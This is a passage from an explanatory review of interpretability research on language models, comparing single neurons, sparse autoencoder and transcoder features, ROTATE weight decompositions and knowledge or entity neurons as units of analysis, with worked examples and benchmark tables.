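Yao and colleagues measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency. The model normally favours the correct verb form by 3.48 in log probability. Mean ablation of the circuit reduces this preference to 0.76, and the 78% loss is the measure of necessity. To measure sufficiency, they gave the circuit its activations from the sentence with the opposite number and ran the rest of the model on the original sentence. The preference moved from $+3.48$ to $-2.29$, which is 83% of the way to the $-3.48$ that changing the subject itself would have produced. Intervening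 on the same head and every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, over 6,000 times as many neurons, raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

This sufficiency test is less demanding than a faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues left the first feedforward block out of their analysis because ablating it at the subject's position destroys the model's behaviour. In a sufficiency test, that block keeps working. They also added some neurons by hand and accepted a circuit that explains about four fifths of the effect, whereas the 200 neurons in Llama explain almost all of it. The difference between 18 and 200 is therefore weak evidence of which model has the simpler mechanism.

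The 18-neuron circuit works beyond the sentences used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, but it failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The eight neurons at the last position may depend on the kind of word there, so the model probably uses other neurons for agreement after an adverb.

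## Deciding whether single neurons are the right unit

For subject-verb agreement, a circuit of neurons can be about as small as a circuit of autoencoder features. Many researchers still think single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding a model, mainly because so many neurons are polysemantic. The activation of such a neuron doesn't show which of several unrelated things the model has detected.

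### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, which the work on compound words already illustrated. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations. To avoid all interference, features need directions at right angles to one another, and two neurons have room for only two such directions. If some interference is acceptable, two neurons can represent more than two features.

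Suppose a layer has to represent the topics "tea", "chess" and "Python" with two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. It can give the topics the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. To read a topic, a later neuron takes the dot product of the activations with that topic's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Topics in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "tea" readout | "chess" readout | "Python" readout |
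|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Python | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tea and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts are perfect when only one topic occurs, even though neuron 1 is active for all three topics and neuron 2 for two. When two topics occur at once, both readouts drop to half strength, and with all three, the signals cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

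Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) also argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* that each neuron in Gemma 2 2B must take part in many facts, because the model has fewer than 250,000 neurons and Google trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. This rules out one neuron per fact, but it doesn't show that neurons are hard to interpret. For example, a neuron that promotes names of capitals takes part in hundreds of facts but has one simple function.

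### What clean neurons leave open

OPT's token detectors can't show whether single neurons are the right unit, because the test for them selects only neurons that fire on a few tokens. It would have found the same detectors even if every other neuron in the model were polysemantic. Superposition also allows for some neurons that represent a single feature, since a model may dedicate a neuron to a very common feature.

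The same goes for universal neurons and for the 23 hand-picked neurons in the Dallas circuit. A fair comparison would apply the same test to the proposed alternative and to either all neurons or a random sample of them. It would also need the score of an untrained network, because some tests are easy to pass.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The main alternative is to learn a new set of units. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from the model, such as the output of a feedforward block, and computes

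$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises active entries in $f$. These entries are the features. They usually far outnumber the dimensions of $x$, and each has its own direction in $W_{\text{dec}}$. In the example, an autoencoder with the three topic directions would turn $(-0.5, 0.87)$ into $(0, 1, 0)$, where only the "chess" feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early paper to apply the idea to language models.

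A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feedforward block's output from the block's input. It is in effect a wider copy of the block in which few neurons are active at a time. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features are easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders.

Both methods lose information. When "tea" and "chess" occur together, the autoencoder in the example computes the features $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and reconstructs $(0.25, 0.43)$, which is half as long as the original $(0.5, 0.87)$. The autoencoders that Ye and colleagues compared with neurons reproduce about 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 59% in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. No feature accounts for the remaining variance, which can still affect the model's predictions.

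The penalty on active features also distorts what the features mean. Suppose one feature stands for words that begin with "s" and another for "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the autoencoder can lower the penalty by building the letter's direction into the "snake" feature and leaving the letter feature off. Someone who relies on the letter feature will then miss "snake" and perhaps many other words. Researchers call this absorption. In the related problem of splitting, several narrow features divide up a concept that one feature could have covered.

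A more basic worry is that the features may come from the autoencoder rather than the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores are similar for trained and untrained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and fixes part of the autoencoder at random values. With classifiers limited to five features each, these autoencoders came within 3–8% of fully trained ones. A version that allowed small changes to its random directions matched ordinary autoencoders on reconstruction and sometimes beat them. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features the model uses.

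### Neurons and learned features on the same benchmark

Ye and colleagues pointed out that a feedforward block already has the structure of these networks. They therefore treated every neuron as a feature and scored it on eight measures, mostly from SAEBench, a benchmark for autoencoders. They tested Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2 and Pythia 70M.

The table gives results for the middle layers of two of them. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a property, such as positive sentiment, from a few units. In automatic description, a language model describes a unit from example texts and then predicts where else the unit will be active. The last measure tests whether switching off a few units can remove a misleading association, such as that between gender and profession.

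| Measure | Model | Autoencoder | Neurons | Ten strongest neurons per token | Neurons in a random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Sparse probing | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Automatic description | Gemma 2 2B | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Automatic description | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
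| Removing an association | Gemma 2 2B | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Removing an association | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

On sparse probing, neurons score only 0.019 below the autoencoder in Gemma and 0.003 below it in Llama. But random models score 0.798 and 0.837, so most of every score is unrelated to what the model learned. Compared with the random models, the Gemma autoencoder gains 0.048 and the neurons gain 0.029, or 60% as much. In Llama, the neurons gain 93% as much as the autoencoder. The uncertainty in the Gemma scores is about 0.16 either way, far more than any of these differences.

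A random model probably does so well because it still gives different words different activations. Among thousands of random neurons, a few will happen to respond to words like "excellent" or "refund", which is enough to sort many reviews. The benchmark can show that a unit carries information about words, but it provides little evidence about whether the unit learned a concept in training.

Automatic description separates the methods better. Autoencoder features score about 0.07 higher than neurons in both models, and real neurons score higher than random ones, though by only 0.03 in Gemma. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token removes most of the autoencoder's advantage, so the difficulty seems to be mainly in describing weak activations. But the ten strongest neurons reproduce only 16% of the variance of the block's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, so a good description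 of them leaves out most of what the block does.

Ye and colleagues warn that the measure of removing associations, on which autoencoders have a fourfold lead, is highly unstable, and in Llama the random model outscored the real neurons. Two other scores come from attempts to change one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing the rest. Edits to neurons succeeded about 1% of the time and edits to autoencoder features 0.2%. Both kinds nearly always left the other facts unchanged, as expected of edits that rarely change even the target fact. Neurons had almost no absorption, compared with about 0.09 for autoencoders, but random neurons also had almost none. Neurons do better more or less by definition on the last two of the eight measures, reconstruction and the share of units that are ever active.

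So the benchmark gives no strong reason to prefer autoencoders, and little reason to think well of neurons either.

#### Reading a random sample

Ye and colleagues also drew 50 units of each kind at random from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. One of the researchers read the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing where the unit came from.

| Unit | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
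|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

This sample avoids the selection problem, and it makes neurons look much less interpretable than a list of detectors does. The reader could make sense of only 28% of the neurons. Geva and colleagues had found patterns for every neuron they sampled, but by a looser standard. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons, but with 50 of each and one reader, the test could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. The transcoder's lead is large enough to take seriously, though most of it consists of surface patterns such as a particular word.

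#### Different units for the same layer

Methods with similar scores can still find different things. For each neuron in this layer, Ye and colleagues looked for the transcoder feature with the most similar output direction, and for each feature, the most similar neuron. Only 527 neurons, or 5.7%, had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For 41% of neurons and 66% of transcoder features, the best match was below 0.3. Both matched and unmatched units included readable ones, and 28% of the unmatched transcoder features they inspected represented concepts.

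The researchers offer two explanations. The transcoder may have split polysemantic neurons into simpler parts, or it may have invented features that the block doesn't use. Low cosines can't distinguish between these explanations, because both superposition and invented features would produce them. Under superposition, a neuron whose output is an equal mix of twelve unrelated feature directions has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$ with each, which counts as no match. Better evidence would come from changing an unmatched feature in the original model and checking whether the predictions shift as the feature's description implies.

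#### Features for facts

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this, and autoencoder features clearly outperformed neurons. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts, switched off selected units and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Features of the residual stream after the feedforward block reduced it by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as neurons did. Descriptions also predicted the features' activations about four times as well as they predicted those of neurons. As the researchers increased the share of facts that a set of features was supposed to respond to, those features became more active. The corresponding neurons were active even when the share was zero.

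However, the ablation comparison is unequal because a feature of the residual stream can contain what attention and all the earlier layers have added, whereas switching off a neuron removes only that neuron's own contribution. To switch off a feature, the researchers also replaced the original vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the reconstruction error can lower the probability by itself. Subtracting the drop caused by reconstruction alone would make the comparison fairer. The results for the descriptions are harder to dismiss, and they are consistent with SAEBench, where autoencoders also have an advantage on the same kind of measure.

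### Splitting one neuron into several concepts

A polysemantic neuron may also be made up of interpretable parts. ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy and colleagues, looks for these parts in the weights, without running the model on any text. It relies on their finding that neurons for a single concept tend to have vocabulary projections with high kurtosis.

For a weight vector $w$ and the output matrix $U$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

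$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \ln\left(1 + \text{kurtosis}(vU)\right) + 1 - \cos(v, w).$$

The kurtosis term favours vectors that affect a few tokens strongly, and the cosine keeps $v$ close to the neuron's actual weights.

If a neuron gives a score of 1 to ten words about riding and ten about parenting, and 0 to the rest of a 1,000-token vocabulary, the kurtosis of its projection is 45. A vector with only the riding words would have a kurtosis of 95. If the neuron's two halves are equally long and at right angles, the riding half has a cosine of 0.71 with the whole neuron. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the riding half has a lower loss than the whole neuron ($-1.99$ against $-1.91$). With $\lambda = 0.3$, the whole neuron has the lower loss ($-1.15$ against $-1.08$). How finely the method divides a neuron therefore depends partly on $\lambda$.

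Repeating the search from a new starting point would mostly find the same part again. To prevent this, ROTATE ignores the tokens that stood out in the parts it has already found, so in the example the next search would turn up the parenting words. The researchers call these parts vocabulary channels and extracted 50 per weight vector. Four runs from different starting points gave largely the same channels.

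#### Do the channels describe the neuron?

Since the method uses no activations, its results need checking against the running model. The researchers had a language model describe each channel of a neuron's gate weights and write 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. They counted a channel as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on the sentences that fit. For comparison, they decomposed the same weights into the closest features of published autoencoders, using either the existing descriptions of those features or new ones.

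| Source of the parts | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, existing descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Autoencoder, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE outperforms the autoencoders in every comparison, but more than half of its channels in Gemma fail the test. The autoencoders are also a weak baseline, because their developers trained them to reconstruct the residual stream rather than to decompose weights.

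In another test, the researchers removed one channel from a neuron's gate weights. The neuron's activation fell to almost zero on texts that matched this channel best and hardly changed on texts that matched other channels. Part of the drop follows from the method, since the researchers assigned each text to the channel with the largest dot product, and removing that channel lowers the activation most on those texts. The small effect on the other texts is more informative. On the output side, removing a channel made its words 87–90% less common when the model put a neuron's output weights into words, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common.

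Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has two functions, depending on the sign of its activation. It activates positively on code and formal text about negative and positive quantities, where its output promotes words like "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", where its output promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". Its gate weights have separate channels for "negative" and "until". The method reveals both functions, while an ordinary list of the neuron's strongest activations would probably have shown only one.

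In a sample of 20 neurons, the channels' top words had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 tokens in the neurons' own projections. An unrelated word would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the neurons as a whole barely favour their channels' words. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as proof that channels bring out words which the ordinary projection hides, but tests with real text are needed to show whether a channel belongs to its neuron. The method also can't find functions unrelated to particular words, such as those of entropy and positional neurons.

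### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers have disagreed most about whether single neurons are the right unit for studying facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to a correct answer, such as "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada. They traced each fact to two to five "knowledge neurons" and reported that setting these to zero made the correct answer less likely.

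Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, it identified one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". These neurons were in the same top layers as those for facts and were just as easy to find. Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "several", but also of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can also describe singular ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", which reflect which words tend to occur together, rather than knowledge.

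They also found the effects too small to support the original claim. Switching off the neurons for grammar overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. An editing method called ROME, which changes feedforward weights, makes GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. But the edited model still answers "Italy" when asked what Rome is the capital of. This is good evidence that the edit changes a one-way link between words rather than a fact the model can use however the question is phrased.

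The small effects are less conclusive, because a model may hold the same information twice. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons where switching off either one alone has little effect, but switching off both makes the answer much less likely. Testing all pairs in even the smallest OPT model would take 680 million runs, so the search covers only neurons the gradient method has already picked out. It would also miss larger groups of duplicates.

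#### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, defended part of the theory by giving up its central assumption. They found the knowledge neurons for several wordings of each fact, then divided the number of neurons that occur for more than one wording by the number of distinct neurons found. If three wordings give neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, only neuron 3 recurs, so the score is 1/6.

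In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' cutoff with all three localisation methods they tried. That share depends on the cutoff, but even the facts above it averaged only 0.16 to 0.19. Erasing the neurons for one wording of a low-scoring fact rarely affected the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all wordings at once worked better, but it doubled the model's perplexity. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons belong to queries rather than facts and that attention selects which neurons become active. This agrees with much of the criticism, since a unit tied to one wording is closer to a token pattern than to a fact.

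*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that the gradient method finds neurons that route information without storing any. In a replication on 20 prompts, eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Twenty prompts and one layer are too few to settle the question for other models, but every claim about knowledge neurons should include a comparison across unrelated facts.

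#### Neurons for entities

The best recent case for single neurons concerns entities rather than facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to a name, whatever the prompt asks about it. They standardised each neuron's activations against ordinary prompts, then ranked neurons by the squared mean of these values divided by their standard deviation. A neuron with standardised activations of 10 and 12 on two prompts scores $11^2/1 = 121$, while one with 2 and 20 has the same mean but scores only $11^2/9 \approx 13$.

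For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5 7B was in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by $-3$, which changes it four times as much as switching the neuron off, removed most of the model's ability to answer questions about Obama but did not affect its answers about Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed such a test.

The researchers then replaced the names in questions with "X", gave "X" the average vector of all entities and activated the original entity's neuron. Among questions the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was in its top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which inflates the 63.3%, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

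Most misspellings and translations of a name led to the same neuron, which suggests that it tracks the entity rather than the string. But some neurons in the published list may respond to the final word of the name instead. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name, and both names in each pair end in the same token.

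Yona and colleagues present these neurons as access points through which the model reaches facts stored elsewhere. This is compatible with the criticism by Niu and colleagues, because a neuron that identifies Obama needn't contain his wife's name. The effects were weaker in Qwen3 8B and inconsistent in Llama, Mistral and OLMo models, and all the entities tested were famous. The first six layers of Qwen2.5 7B have about 114,000 neurons, far too few for every person and place in its training text to have its own, so obscure entities presumably share neurons.

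### Choosing a unit for the question

The right unit depends on what one wants to find out.

| Question | Unit to start with | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| What does each part of a layer do, and how much of it is in use? | Single neurons, all of them or a random sample | Weak activations as well as strong ones |
| What produced this answer? | Groups of neurons | Ablate the group together, and ablate everything else |
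| Where does the model keep a fact? | Groups of neurons found with several wordings | Reversed questions and unrelated facts |
| Why does one neuron respond to unrelated texts? | Parts of the neuron's weights | New sentences written from each part's description |
| Which concepts does the model represent that nobody has thought to look for? | Autoencoder or transcoder features | A random model, and the reconstruction error |

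Single neurons are a sensible default because they need no further training and their contributions add up exactly to the block's output. Comparing probes that use different numbers of neurons is a quick way to check whether single neurons are enough for a known concept. If the best single neuron identifies the concept 97% of the time and 50 neurons together reach 98%, a different unit would add little. If the figures are 70% and 98%, the concept is spread over many neurons, and no description of one neuron will capture it.

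In that case, the direction the larger probe learned is often a better choice than an autoencoder feature. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of the concept, often outperform autoencoders. Autoencoders are more useful when nobody yet knows what to look for, and so there are no labels. Researchers can then train a probe for any concept the autoencoder suggests and test it on the original model, without the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
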